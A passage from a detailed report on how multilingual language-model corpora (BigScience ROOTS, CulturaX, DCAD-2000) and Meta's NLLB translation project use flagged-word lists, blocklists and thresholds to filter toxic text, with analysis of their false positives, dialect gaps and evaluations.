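Vietnamese has the opposite difficulty, because writers put a space between syllables as well as between words, so the filter also checks groups of two or three neighbouring syllables. The code adds matching groups to the number of listed words but leaves the total word count unchanged. If a syllable and a phrase containing it are both on the list, one use of the phrase counts twice. A threshold of 1% can therefore be stricter in Vietnamese than in English, and comparing two languages' thresholds is of little use without also comparing their lists.

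As with mC4's lists, the program misses any word form that is not listed. This matters in Basque, which adds many endings to its nouns, and in Arabic, which joins "and" and "the" to the start of the following word. Speakers could add the common forms of each term, but a short list chosen for precision probably missed many of them.

### Setting and checking the thresholds

BigScience gave speakers an interactive tool with a slider for each filter, so they could see which pages a setting would remove. It also showed how the ratios were distributed across a sample and let speakers upload their own word list. The team published the resulting thresholds with its code.

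Looking at removed text can catch serious mistakes. In another part of the project, an early cleaning procedure reduced one set of web pages to 7 megabytes. The team looked at examples and found that the program was deleting the text of articles that appeared at several addresses, because it treated them as repeated menus. Fixing this increased the set to 134 megabytes. The recovery was much larger than the one in mC4's Chinese text, and it came before BLOOM's training instead of years later.

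Toxicity errors are harder to find in this way because they are rarer. The online tool can handle at most 5,000 documents at a time, according to BigScience's *Data filtering* page. The flagged-word filter removed about 1% of pages, so a full sample would contain around 50 removed pages. A speaker who read all 50 and found no mistakes could conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most about 6% of removals were wrong. To find the pornography that the filter had missed, the speaker would have to search the other 4,950 pages.

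### Removal rates by language

Laurençon and colleagues report the share of OSCAR pages that the filters removed in total. The table shows those figures next to the total amount of text in ROOTS, including the chosen sources.

| Language | OSCAR pages removed by all filters | Text in ROOTS (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 48.8% | 18.6 |
| Hindi | 25.7% | 24.6 |
| Chinese | 23.1% | 261.8 |
| Vietnamese | 21.3% | 43.7 |
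| Catalan | 21.1% | 17.8 |
| Arabic | 20.3% | 74.9 |
| English | 17.2% | 485.0 |
| French | 17.0% | 208.2 |
| Spanish | 16.9% | 175.1 |
| Urdu | 15.8% | 2.8 |
| Portuguese | 12.6% | 79.3 |
| Indonesian | 10.4% | 20.0 |
| Basque | 5.2% | 2.4 |

The Bengali figure is almost useless as a measure of pornography. The flagged-word filter removed only about 1% of pages in each language, so other filters must have caused nearly all the Bengali removals. Those filters removed pages with repeated text, leftover page code, too few words, or too few common grammatical words (such as "the" and "of" in English).

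One of these filters could also have removed harmless informal writing. It discarded pages that a simple statistical model, trained on the openings of Wikipedia articles, predicted poorly. Slang and dialect differ from encyclopedia prose, so pages written in them could fail this test even if they contained no flagged words. BigScience knew of this problem and had native speakers set lenient thresholds to limit it.

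The flagged-word filter removed 1%, far less than the 8% that the English list removed from C4. Involving speakers may not explain the whole difference, because BigScience also narrowed the target to pornography and replaced the single-match rule with a ratio. Any of these three changes could have lowered the removal rate, and the project ran no comparison that would separate their effects.

Similar removal rates across languages don't mean the filter worked equally well in each. Suppose 3% of pages in one language and 1% in another are pornographic. If the filter removes 1% of pages in both and every removal is correct, it misses two-thirds of the pornography in the first language and none in the second. In English, the OSCAR pages tended to have higher flagged-word ratios than the chosen sources even after filtering. Some pornography may have remained, but legitimate pages about sex could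 also explain the difference.

### Later adaptations of the lists

Other builders adapted the original lists without a large volunteer project. Sarti and Nissim (2022), in *IT5*, trained three models on Italian text at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. They filtered the Italian part of mC4 with a hand-picked subset of Shutterstock's Italian and English lists, removing each sentence that contained a listed word and keeping the rest of the page.

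Removing only the matching sentence limits the damage from a false positive. If one sentence in a 30-sentence article contains a listed word, mC4's rule removes all 30 and the IT5 rule removes one. But the remaining text may not make sense where the sentence was cut, and a medical article could lose the sentences that explain its subject. The program also discarded pages left with fewer than five sentences, so one or two matches could still eliminate a short page.

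The subset could not restore pages that mC4 had already removed. If Google had applied the Italian list to Italian pages, IT5's filter should have found few of the listed Italian words. The English words may have had more effect, since mC4 probably checked each language only against its own list. Italian uses English borrowings such as "sex appeal", so the choice of English entries could matter even in an Italian corpus.

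Sarti and Nissim did not measure the effect of their word selection. They say that cleaning roughly halved the corpus, but they give its size as about 215 gigabytes both before and after. The cleaning also included rules on sentence length, punctuation, privacy notices and language, so even reliable totals would not show how much text the word list removed. The IT5 models beat earlier systems, including the multilingual mT5, on six of eight tasks, but they also differed from mT5 in training languages and size, so this result doesn't show whether the word list helped.

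Revisions can also be lost when someone reuses a list. Xpark, a later data-processing library, gives three sources for its flagged words: BigScience's tool, Shutterstock's list and Data-Juicer, a toolkit from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Xpark's developers merged these lists without editing them, they restored words that BigScience's speakers had deliberately removed.

### How much a few speakers can settle

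Few speakers helped choose the thresholds for each language. BigScience's credits name one native speaker who helped choose the filter settings for Basque and one for Bengali, along with one person for Vietnamese and two for Chinese. Others may have helped without being named, and the credits do not list who compiled the flagged-word lists. Still, a single contributor can easily overlook a word's regional meaning, and the mistake may go unnoticed if nobody else checks the list.

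Where contributors live could also matter, because people who have lived abroad for many years may be less familiar with new slang, including the coded terms that spammers use to avoid filters. The Basque contributor worked at the University of the Basque Country, while one of the two Chinese contributors worked at Queen Mary University of London. However, an employer's address does not show where someone grew up or which websites they read. Limiting the lists to plainly pornographic words reduces the risk that outdated knowledge will cause false positives, but it does not help contributors recognise terms they have never seen.

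Speakers of one language can also disagree because they use the same word differently. In Spain, *coger* is an everyday verb meaning "to take", as in taking a bus, but in Mexico and Argentina it commonly means "to have sex". Under BigScience's instructions, it would stay off the list because it has an everyday use somewhere. This rule favours keeping pages, but it works only if someone on the team knows the everyday use and mentions it.

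BigScience sought regional variety in its sources, and the websites it collected for ROOTS included 108 in Spanish, but it used one set of filter settings for Spanish pages from every country. To test whether those settings worked equally well across the Spanish-speaking world, the team would have needed people from several countries to judge the same removed and retained pages independently. It published no such comparison for any language, and no false-positive or false-negative rates.

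## CulturaX: blocked websites and automatic thresholds in 167 languages

Researchers at the University of Oregon and Adobe Research, both in the United States, released the CulturaX pretraining corpus in 2023. Most of its filters come from BigScience, but a program calculates the thresholds that BigScience had asked native speakers to choose. *CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2024) gives two reasons for the change. Recruiting experienced speakers for every language would cost too much. Also, BigScience chose its thresholds from samples of a few thousand pages, and some were so near the edge of the range of values in the full corpus that the filters removed almost nothing.

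CulturaX merges version 3.1.0 of mC4 with four releases of OSCAR. Cleaning removed 46.48% of the documents, leaving 7.2 billion of the original 13.5 billion, with 6.3 trillion tokens. Most of this removal had little to do with toxicity.

| Step | Documents removed (millions) | Share of starting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked websites | 32 | 0.2% |
| Twelve text metrics, one of them flagged words | 5,166 | 38.2% |
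| Near-identical pages | 788 | 5.8% |
| Repeated web addresses | 292 | 2.2% |
| Total | 6,278 | 46.5% |

Only the website blocklist and the flagged-word metric are meant to catch toxic pages. The other metrics measure problems such as repeated text, stray symbols and very short lines.

### What mC4's word lists had already removed

mC4 supplied two-thirds of the starting documents, without the pages that its banned-word lists had removed. Such a page could return only through OSCAR. The OSCAR team extracts text from Common Crawl with its own software, which *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* describes, and doesn't use mC4's lists. OSCAR could therefore restore some of the missing pages, but only those that happened to be in one of its four releases.

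CulturaX probably escaped the worst of the Chinese and Japanese losses, because the version number and language-confidence threshold both suggest that Nguyen and colleagues used the corrected mC4. Version 3.1.0 is the revision in which Chung and colleagues dropped the list entries that matched more than 10% of a language's pages. Nguyen and colleagues give the threshold as "0.95%", presumably a slip for the revised version's 95%. However, they also say that mC4 draws on 71 monthly crawls, which is true only of the original. Their copy came from AllenAI, an American research institute, whose notes on Hugging Face explain the word filter for English but do not mention the Chinese and Japanese entries. Even in the corrected version, entries below the 10% cut-off stayed on the lists, so the mC4 data in CulturaX still lacks the pages they removed.

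### A French blocklist for school networks

CulturaX removes any page whose address matches the UT1 blocklist. The AI & Human Rights Index's *Blacklists UT1* credits the list to Fabrice Prigent at Université Toulouse Capitole in France. Nguyen and colleagues say the university provides it to help school administrators regulate internet use. People and automated programs have contributed more than 3.7 million records, and the list changes two or three times a week. It was still in use in January 2026, when an unpacked copy tracked by Ecosyste.ms was updated. In his notes, Prigent acknowledges that "mistakes may exist" and asks users to email him corrections.

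The list has dozens of categories, and OpenWrt, open-source software for routers, lets users choose among them. Some are close to what a corpus builder would call toxic, such as "adult", "agressif" (aggressive) and gambling. Others cover the press, cooking, manga and religious associations. A school may want to block manga during lessons, but that doesn't justify excluding it from a language model's training data.

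Nguyen and colleagues do not say which categories they used, beyond giving pornography and hacking as examples. They probably did not use all of them, since blocking press, shopping, sports and blog sites would surely have removed more than 0.24% of the documents. The choice affects false positives. The list in OpenWrt has a separate category for sex education, so a builder could block pornography and keep many sites that teach teenagers about contraception. It also has a category for sects, but deciding which religious groups are sects is a value judgment, and France and the United States have long disagreed about it.

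It is hard to tell how well UT1 covers sites in non-European languages. A GitHub user reported that most entries were adult websites, followed by redirect domains, which people use to get around filters. The user did not break the entries down by language. The best available clue is the share of pages that the list removed from CulturaX, which was about 0.30% in both English and French, 0.08% in Chinese, 0.06% in Indonesian and 0.04% in Persian.

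The low rates could mean that the list includes few Indonesian or Persian sites. But Indonesia and Iran both ban pornography, so there may also be less of it to find in those languages. The rates also don't divide neatly between European languages and the rest. The rate was 0.52% in Korean, one of the highest, and only 0.03% in Catalan. OSCAR's builders had already applied an earlier edition of the same list to their pages, which further complicates the comparison. To measure coverage directly, Persian speakers would need to collect pornographic sites in Persian independently and check how many UT1 includes.

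### Flagged words from BigScience and GitHub

For the 13 languages that BigScience had filtered, CulturaX reuses BigScience's flagged-word lists. For other languages, Nguyen and colleagues searched for lists online and preferred those on personal GitHub accounts, saying that such lists are "often crafted by native speakers". They do not name the lists they chose or report having speakers check them. A personal account is weak evidence of who wrote a list, since anyone can copy or machine-translate one and upload it.

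The lists also differ in what they treat as toxic, so CulturaX has no single definition of toxicity for all its languages. BigScience's lists cover only pornographic vocabulary, while a list written for a chat program probably includes insults, slurs and perhaps blasphemy. A flagged-word ratio of 1% may therefore indicate pornography in Hindi, which has a BigScience list, but an angry argument in Turkish, which doesn't.

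### Thresholds from each language's own pages

To set a threshold, the program calculates the flagged-word ratio of every page in a language, or of a quarter of the pages in the largest languages. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these ratios, and the filter removes every page above it. For metrics where a low value is bad, such as confidence in the language label, the program uses the 10th percentile instead.

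Nguyen and colleagues call this a variant of the interquartile range method, a standard way of finding outliers. But the standard method measures the spread of the middle half of the data and marks values far outside it, so it may find no outliers, whereas a percentile cuts off a fixed share of pages even when none is unusual. The researchers tried five pairs of percentiles, from 25 and 75 to 5 and 95, and chose 10 and 90 because these gave the best data quality in a sample of languages. They do not say which languages they sampled or how they judged quality.

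This example applies the rule to three invented languages with 1,000 pages each. It assumes the best case for the filter, in which every toxic page contains a listed word and has a higher ratio than any acceptable page. In language B, the list includes a common word with an innocent meaning.

| | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages | 20 | 20 | 250 |
| Pages with a listed word | 30 | 300 | 300 |
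| Threshold | Zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| Pages removed | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Acceptable pages removed | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Toxic pages kept | 0 | 0 | 150 |

In A, 970 pages have no listed words, so the ratio at the 90th percentile is zero and a single listed word is enough to remove a page. In B and C, the threshold is the ratio that separates the top 100 pages from the rest. Unless many pages have the same ratio, the filter removes 10% of pages or all pages with a listed word, whichever is fewer.

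The rule therefore treats about 10% of pages as toxic in any language where listed words are common, and every page with a listed word as toxic where they are rare. It does so without any information about how much toxic text the language has. An explicit quota, like the 5% that the builders of the Swiss model Apertus later chose, has the same weakness but is easier to notice.

Nguyen and colleagues do not report the thresholds, but judging by the list sizes and earlier removal rates, English probably resembled language A. BigScience's English list leaves out common words such as "sex" and is much shorter than Shutterstock's, which had matched about 8% of pages in C4. mC4 had also removed nearly all English pages with a word on Shutterstock's list. If fewer than 10% of the remaining pages contained a flagged word, the threshold was zero, and CulturaX removed any English page with one match.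 BigScience had used a ratio to avoid removing long pages for a single match.

CulturaX applies the same percentile rule to perplexity, which measures how little a page resembles Wikipedia. BigScience's speakers had set lenient perplexity limits to protect informal writing, but CulturaX removes roughly the highest-scoring tenth of pages in each language.

### What the removals by language can show

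The table shows how many documents each stage removed in five of the 42 languages with the most text. The percentages are shares of each language's starting documents, and "duplicates" covers both near-identical pages and pages with repeated addresses.

| Language | Starting documents (millions) | Blocked websites (millions) | Text metrics (millions) | Duplicates (millions) | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
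| English | 5,783 | 17.16 (0.30%) | 2,179 (37.7%) | 346 (6.0%) | 44.0% |
| Chinese | 444 | 0.34 (0.08%) | 186 (41.8%) | 40 (8.9%) | 50.8% |
| Persian | 119 | 0.05 (0.04%) | 48 (40.7%) | 11 (9.1%) | 49.8% |
| Korean | 46 | 0.24 (0.52%) | 21 (44.8%) | 5 (10.0%) | 55.4% |
| Bengali | 21 | 0.05 (0.24%) | 7 (33.6%) | 1 (6.6%) | 40.5% |

The column for text metrics combines all twelve, so it does not show how many pages the flagged-word filter removed. That filter's threshold is the 90th percentile, so it could remove at most about 10% of pages, or roughly 1.3 billion across the corpus, and the real number could be far smaller. 62% of pages survived all twelve metrics. Only 28% (0.9¹²) would have survived if each metric had independently removed 10%, so the metrics must often have removed the same pages, or some must have removed less than 10%.

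These rates are weak evidence about the web in each language. Bengali, for example, had the highest removal rate of the 13 languages that BigScience filtered, but the lowest of these 42 in CulturaX. The two projects started from different pages and set thresholds differently. BigScience's speakers chose their own thresholds, and removal rates ranged from 5% to 49%. CulturaX's text metrics removed between 34% and 48% in all 42 languages, largely because the percentile rule pushes every language towards the same rate.

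To estimate the flagged-word filter's false-positive rate in Korean, someone would have to separate the pages it removed from the rest of the 21 million, then have Korean speakers read samples of both removed and retained pages. Nguyen and colleagues do not report having speakers read such samples in any language.

CulturaX tested the cleaning process as a whole. For English, German and Vietnamese, it trained one model on a 40-gigabyte sample of the original pages and another on the half or so that remained after cleaning. On XNLI, the sentence-logic test that Google had used to compare versions of mC4, accuracy rose with cleaning from 81.0% to 81.9% in English, from 75.0% to 76.2% in German and from 74.9% to 76.3% in Vietnamese. The gain could have come entirely from removing duplicates and broken pages, and the test did not measure toxic output.

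In some small languages, toxicity filtering hardly matters because so little text is left. The revised mC4 had more than 4 billion characters labelled as Somali, but UONLP's *CulturaX* download page lists only 39 Somali documents. The likely cause is that Nguyen and colleagues ran a second language detector on the mC4 pages and removed any page on which it disagreed with the first. Some of the discarded pages may have been real Somali, as with Welsh in the revised mC4.

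### DCAD-2000: cleaning as anomaly detection

The DCAD-2000 corpus extends automatic cleaning to 2,282 languages. Researchers at Tsinghua University, the Chinese company ModelBest and two research institutions in Munich built it. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025) argue in *DCAD-2000* that a separate threshold for each metric adapts poorly to differences between languages and sources. For example, Chinese pages averaged 690 words in one of their sources and 1,975 in another.

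Their program measures eight features of each page, all of which CulturaX also used, including the flagged-word ratio. It rescales each feature by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. It then looks for pages with unusual combinations of values, using an algorithm called Isolation Forest. The algorithm picks a feature at random, cuts the pages into two groups at a random value, and repeats this until each page is alone. An unusual page tends to end up alone after only a few cuts. After building many such trees of cuts, the program gives the page a score:

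Anomaly score = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

Here *h* is the average number of cuts it took to isolate the page, and *c* is the number expected for a typical page. With 256 pages in each tree, *c* is about 10.2. A page that took four cuts would score 0.76, and one that took ten would score 0.51. The program removes pages whose score reaches a threshold, which Shen and colleagues left at the algorithm's default.

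As a result, a page full of obscenities may be kept if its other seven features are ordinary, and a harmless page with an odd layout may be removed even if it contains no flagged words. The algorithm also has no information about whether high or low values are bad. If a list included a very common word, pages without it could look unusual. If pornographic spam made up a large share of a language's pages, it would look normal, whereas CulturaX's percentile rule would at least remove the worst tenth.

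Cleaning removed about 7.69% of documents. This can't be compared with CulturaX's 46.48%, because much of the material had already been through other filters. Neither figure is a toxicity rate. Shen and colleagues also trained a small language model on data cleaned in different ways. Their method beat fixed thresholds, applied with BigScience's code, in eight of nine languages and tied in Telugu. These tests covered skills such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, so they don't show whether the method finds toxic pages.

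The flagged words come from Toxicity-200, Meta's set of word lists for 200 languages, and from a public collection on GitHub. Toxicity-200 does not cover most of DCAD-2000's languages, and many probably have no list at all. The sample record on the corpus's download page, OpenBMB's *DCAD-2000* (2025), is a 16-word text in Ghotuo, a Nigerian language that is not in Toxicity-200. Its flagged-word ratio is zero. A zero can mean either that the program found no listed words or that it had no list for the language, and the record does not show which.

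In a language with no flagged-word list, every page gets a ratio of zero, so the ratio cannot distinguish between pages. The Ghotuo record also has a perplexity of 500, the default for languages in which the builders had no model to calculate it. The program is left with features such as length, repetition and symbols, none of which measures toxicity, so a fluent page of racial abuse in Ghotuo would look like any other fluent page. Averaging the flagged-word ratios by language could also make the languages without lists appear to have the cleanest pages.

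Anomaly detection can also fail when most of the pages under a label are bad. DCAD-2000 removed only 17% of the documents labelled as Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete, and kept 1.37 million. Almost none of the documents with this label can be real web pages in Linear A. They are more likely to be corrupted text that the software mislabelled, and the algorithm treated most of them as normal because they resemble each other.

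DCAD-2000 makes it easier for speakers to check the filter. Each record includes its eight feature values, and OpenBMB tells users to select the files marked "keep", which suggests that the removed pages are also available. If so, a Swahili speaker could sort the removed pages by flagged-word ratio and read those with the highest ratios. With CulturaX, the same speaker would first have to compare it with mC4 and OSCAR to find the missing pages, then recalculate the ratios.

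## No Language Left Behind: offensive-word lists for 200 languages

Meta built Toxicity-200, one of the two sources of DCAD-2000's flagged words, for No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a 2022 project whose main model translates between 202 languages. The team wanted to use it to catch "added toxicity", meaning an offensive word in a translation that matches nothing offensive in the original.

*No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of translations that contain offensive language absent from the source. A Northern Kurdish sentence about a dinosaur's large second claw became an English remark about the size of a penis because the model mistranslated the word for "claw". A Wolof sentence about biological clocks became one about "self-absorbed idiots", an insult that matched no word in the source.

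No Language Left Behind used word lists because most of its 200 languages had no labelled examples for training a toxicity classifier. A translator can write a word list in almost any language, and other speakers can check it. The team accepted that lists would miss abuse that contains no offensive words.

### From an English list to 200

The team compiled a list in mostly American English and had professional translators adapt it. For each entry, the final version of their template gave the category (such as slur or sexual term), the part of speech, how formal or vulgar the word was, and a reference to a dictionary definition of its toxic sense. Translators could add inflected forms. In a separate section, they could list and explain up to about forty common toxic expressions that had no easy English equivalent. The template also included space for a second translator to review the list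 and suggest more words, though it is unclear how many lists were reviewed this way.

The lists cover profanity, frequent insults, hate speech, bullying, pornographic terms, and words for body parts associated with sex, even when the words are not vulgar. BigScience had told its speakers to delete insults and medical words, so the two projects' lists define toxicity differently. The broader definition does little harm when checking translations. A correct translation of a biology article names the same organs as the original, so the check finds no added toxicity. But the same list would delete the article under mC4's rule, which removes a page for a single match.

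Some translators may have been unable to take part. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues note that writing down abusive language is unsafe in some places, so they warned translators about the content and let them refuse. They also note that small languages have few professional translators, so a list is more likely to reflect one person's view of what is offensive.

### Second meanings, inflection, dialects and slurs

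Many offensive words also have an innocent meaning. The English noun "slag" is waste from smelting metal as well as an insult. The team replaced ambiguous words with phrases of two or three words. A list might contain "you slag" instead of "slag". This would avoid flagging articles about steelmaking but miss the insult in other phrasings. The program converts text to lower case before searching, so it can't distinguish the name Dick from the vulgar noun.

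The lists range from 36 to 6,078 entries, with a median of 143. Inflection makes some lists much longer than others. The Polish list has 2,004 entries and the Czech one 2,534, because a single insult in these languages can take many endings. A list's length therefore depends on grammar as well as on how many different insults it covers. Translators could include deliberate misspellings, but the team did not ask for them.

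The program looks for an entry with a space or the edge of a line on each side, so it doesn't find "ass" inside "bass". For Chinese, Korean, Burmese, Assamese and Odia, it first uses software to split the text into smaller units. But a follow-up paper, *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2023), left out 27 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai, because the program could not reliably tell where words began and ended. Hindi puts spaces between words, so the problem there may be how the program handles vowel signs.

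The follow-up's test sentences included "doff" as a nonsense word. The larger of two NLLB models often produced toxic translations of it, while the smaller one did not. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have treated it as "dof", South African slang for "stupid". Those toxic translations were mistakes, but if a South African had written "dof" and the English list lacked the word, a faithful translation would be wrongly counted as added toxicity.

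The lists can distinguish between dialects only where the project treats them as separate languages. The follow-up does this for nine varieties of Arabic, including Moroccan and Mesopotamian, but it has a single list for Spanish. That list must either include or omit *coger* for all Spanish speakers, though the word commonly means "to take" in Spain and is vulgar slang for having sex in Mexico.

Slurs were probably the hardest category. Some English slurs target groups that have no comparable history elsewhere, and a translator who feels obliged to fill every row may supply a word that nobody uses as a slur. The team therefore began asking translators whether an equivalent existed before asking them for one. Slurs with no English counterpart, such as caste slurs in Indian languages, proved a harder problem to solve. Translators could enter them only in the section for additions, and Costa-jussà,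 Cross and colleagues found that "unrestricted additions generate noise, while restricted additions generate friction". They mention collecting suggestions directly from speakers as an alternative to starting from English.

Even when a word has a close translation, the translation may be more offensive. NLLB's model sometimes translated "queer" into Spanish or Catalan as *marica*, which has a related meaning but is much more insulting. A translator who listed *marica* as the equivalent of "queer" would make the same mistake.

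### Removing unbalanced sentence pairs

A translation model learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Small languages have few such pairs, so the NLLB team used a program to search web text for sentences that seemed to match, and some of the matches were wrong. The team read a sample of training pairs containing words from its offensive-word lists and found that many were not proper translations. Usually the offensive word appeared in only one of the two sentences. A model trained on such pairs can learn to insert obscenities into harmless text.

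The filter counts the different listed terms on each side and removes the pair if the counts differ by more than one:

|terms in source − terms in target| > 1

These invented pairs show how it works.

| Pair | Terms in English | Terms in other language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue with two swear words, correctly translated | 2 | 2 | Kept |
| Harmless sentence wrongly matched with a string of insults | 0 | 3 | Removed |
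| Harmless sentence wrongly matched with one obscenity | 0 | 1 | Kept |
| Medical sentence naming two organs, correctly translated, with both organs missing from the other list | 2 | 0 | Removed |

The filter keeps the film dialogue, which a corpus filter would discard, because a translator has to be able to translate swearing. The medical sentence is a false positive caused by a gap in one list, and such gaps are more likely in short lists.

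The team chose a difference of at least two terms because a single match was often wrong. They had tested the lists on English comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had published with toxicity labels, and on machine translations of those comments.

| Comments | False positives, one term | False negatives, one term | False positives, two terms | False negatives, two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 6.6% | 28.5% | 0.4% | 80.2% |
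| French translations | 6.7% | 36.3% | 0.6% | 85.8% |
| Average across languages with good translations | 2.6% | 77.1% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

The columns show the error rates when one listed term is enough to flag a comment and when two are needed. With one term, the average false-positive rate is lower than in English, but the lists miss 77% of the toxic comments. A list that matches few comments produces few false positives. The lists may have missed some comments because translation had softened the insults.

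Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues trained models with and without a set of filters that included the toxicity filter. The filtered models tended to produce less toxic output, but the other filters also removed poorly matched sentence pairs and duplicates, so it is unclear how much the word lists contributed. The follow-up tested the toxicity filter separately in eight languages. Removing pairs whose toxic-term counts differed by more than one cut total detected toxicity by 18%, from 17,080 cases to 14,007, though it rose in Basque, Western Persian and Traditional Chinese. Removing every pair with unequal counts cut the total by 89%, to 1,853, with little loss of translation quality. The same lists were used to filter the training data and measure the output, so the results don't cover insults missing from the lists.

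The team made one exception to its policy of targeting only added toxicity. To get more training data, it machine-translated web text from one language into another, and it filtered this material for toxicity in general because crawled text contains so much pornography and abuse. It presumably used the software's setting that removes any translation pair with too many listed terms on either side, so Toxicity-200 probably worked much like an ordinary web filter here.

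### Subtracting the rate in the Bible

The team also wanted to know which of its text collections contained the most toxicity in each language. Raw counts would be misleading because some lists match ordinary words more often than others. To correct for this, the team measured how often each list matched the Christian Bible and subtracted that rate:

Calibrated rate = rate in the collection − rate in the Bible

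The Bible has been translated into many languages, with roughly the same content in each. If one language's list matches it seven times as often as another's, the difference probably comes from the lists or the wording of the translations. Most matches are likely to be harmless. The King James Version, for example, uses "ass" to mean a donkey. The match rate on the Bible therefore estimates how often a list flags text that few people would call toxic.

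Suppose listed terms make up 0.9% of film subtitles in language A and 0.5% in language B, while the rates in the Bible are 0.7% and 0.1%. Subtracting the Bible rates leaves 0.2% for A and 0.4% for B, so B now looks more toxic than A instead of less.

Subtracting the Bible rate works only if a list produces false matches equally often in the Bible and in subtitles. If a list includes an ordinary word for donkey, it will produce more false matches in the Bible, and the subtraction would hide some real swearing in the subtitles. False matches on words that don't appear in the Bible, such as the names of car parts, will go uncorrected. The Bible also contains sexual and violent passages, so its true rate may not be zero. Where no Bible was available, the team left the figures uncorrected, which makes them hard to compare with the others.

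The No Language Left Behind team used the calibration to compare collections and found more potential toxicity in subtitles than in sentence pairs mined from the web. Subtracting a rate changes a language's total but does not identify which matches are mistakes, so it can't be used to restore wrongly flagged sentences.

### The human evaluation in eight languages

In the follow-up, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues asked native speakers to check the lists. They used an NLLB model to translate HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences built from templates, such as "I am a disabled parent." None of the English sentences contains a term on the English list, so any listed term in a translation is suspect. A linguist for each language read every translation containing a listed term and judged whether the term was toxic in context. The instructions gave "You should feel nothing but a small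 prick" as an example of a harmless use.

The linguists also read between 255 and 280 unflagged translations per language, chosen from the topics and templates most likely to produce toxic words.

| Language | Flagged sentences | Wrongly flagged | Unflagged sentences read | Toxic sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 279 | 0 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 271 | 0 |
| French | 898 | 1 (0.1%) | 276 | 8 (2.9%) |
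| Basque | 4,802 | 45 (0.9%) | 279 | 7 (2.5%) |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 (5.9%) | 255 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 (35.8%) | 273 | 0 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 29 (59.2%) | 280 | 0 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | – | 280 | 2 (0.7%) |

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues report false-positive rates below 1% in five languages, using the term to mean the share of flagged sentences that were harmless. One of the five is Traditional Chinese, where the list flagged nothing, so there was no rate to calculate. The false-positive rate as usually defined, the share of harmless sentences that were flagged, was below 0.1% in every language. Even the Persian list flagged only 427 of more than 470,000 harmless sentences.

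The linguists counted a miss only if an unflagged sentence contained another form of a word already on the list, such as a plural. If a sentence contained a slur that wasn't on the list in any form, they were told not to mark it, even if they found it toxic. The results therefore suggest that the lists are missing few forms of the words they include, but don't show whether they include the right words. The miss rates are percentages of unflagged sentences, not of toxic ones. If the French rate of 2.9% held for all unflagged sentences, the list would have missed about 13,700 toxic translations and caught 897. The true number of missed forms is probably lower, because the sample came from the riskiest sentences.

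Only one person, either a researcher on the study or a colleague, judged each language's flags, so the evaluation can't show how much speakers would disagree. The eight languages also came from a group that excluded some of the worst lists. The researchers had dropped Igbo and Pangasinan because too many entries depended on context. They had also dropped any language in which more than 5% of translations were flagged, because they had found that lists with rates that high were malformed.

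### Different text, different error rates

The same linguists checked translations of FLORES-200, a set of sentences from Wikimedia sites. The word lists flagged only 37 translations across the eight languages, and 32 of those flags were wrong. In Kinyarwanda, 19 of 23 flags (83%) were wrong, compared with 5.9% on HolisticBias. This is partly because encyclopedic text contains very little real toxicity, so false flags make up a larger share of the total. But the Kinyarwanda list also flagged harmless sentences more often, at about 1.9% of the roughly 1,000 sentences in FLORES-200 compared with 0.07% of those in HolisticBias. This is probably because HolisticBias repeats a limited set of words about people, while encyclopedic text covers animals, anatomy and history, so listed words are more likely to appear in it with harmless meanings.

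If errors were independent, a rate of 1.9% per sentence would give a harmless 30-sentence page a 44% chance of containing at least one wrong match. Real errors cluster, so the share of pages affected would be smaller, but it could still be far higher than the HolisticBias figures suggest.

Both sets also consist of machine translations from English, and translators made most of the lists from English too. The lists may therefore fit the test sentences better than they fit Persian or Kinyarwanda web pages, whose writers use slang and dialect that translation from English would not produce. The evaluation supports only the claim that a translated list can have few false positives on translated test sentences, and it does not measure the error rate on ordinary web pages.

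### Where the lists went next

Meta turned the lists into a detection tool called ETOX and used it in its later translation work. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) applied ETOX to speech translation and found added toxicity in an average of 0.15% of translations on one test set. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023) used the lists to stop a model from producing certain words as it translates. That paper left out Igbo, Burmese, Nepali and Assamese because their lists flagged too much.

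The lists performed much worse on recorded speech than in the human evaluation. *Seamless* (2023) reports that only 41% of the flags on software-transcribed Spanish speech were correct, although the linguist who read 1,827 flagged Spanish translations had found no mistakes. The lists caught 33% of the toxic speech in Spanish, 3% in Arabic, 2% in Bengali and Korean, and none in Mandarin. Transcription errors could explain some of this, since the lists can't match a swear word that was transcribed incorrectly. *MuTox* (2024) introduced a trained classifier for speech. Its developers hoped it would replace such methods and planned to use it to find faults in the lists.

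Other researchers adopted the lists partly because of the human evaluation. *ReSeTOX* (2023), which describes a way to reduce toxic translations, cites that evaluation as finding low false-positive rates for most languages and "no lack of morphological variants". However, some forms are missing in French and Basque. *Nollywood* (2024) used ETOX to look for toxic language in film dialogue, and TextDetox, a 2024 research competition, added Toxicity-200 words to its lists for nine languages.

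DCAD-2000 uses the lists to clean a pretraining corpus, which is further from their original purpose. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues had warned against assuming that the lists were suitable for moderating content. Someone using the lists to check a translation can look at the source text to see whether a listed word belongs there, but a web page usually has no source text.

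## Perspective API: a comment classifier used outside American English

Perspective API is an online service that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google unit based in New York, launched it in 2017 to help publishers moderate readers' comments. Its users have included the *New York Times*, *El País* and Reddit, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

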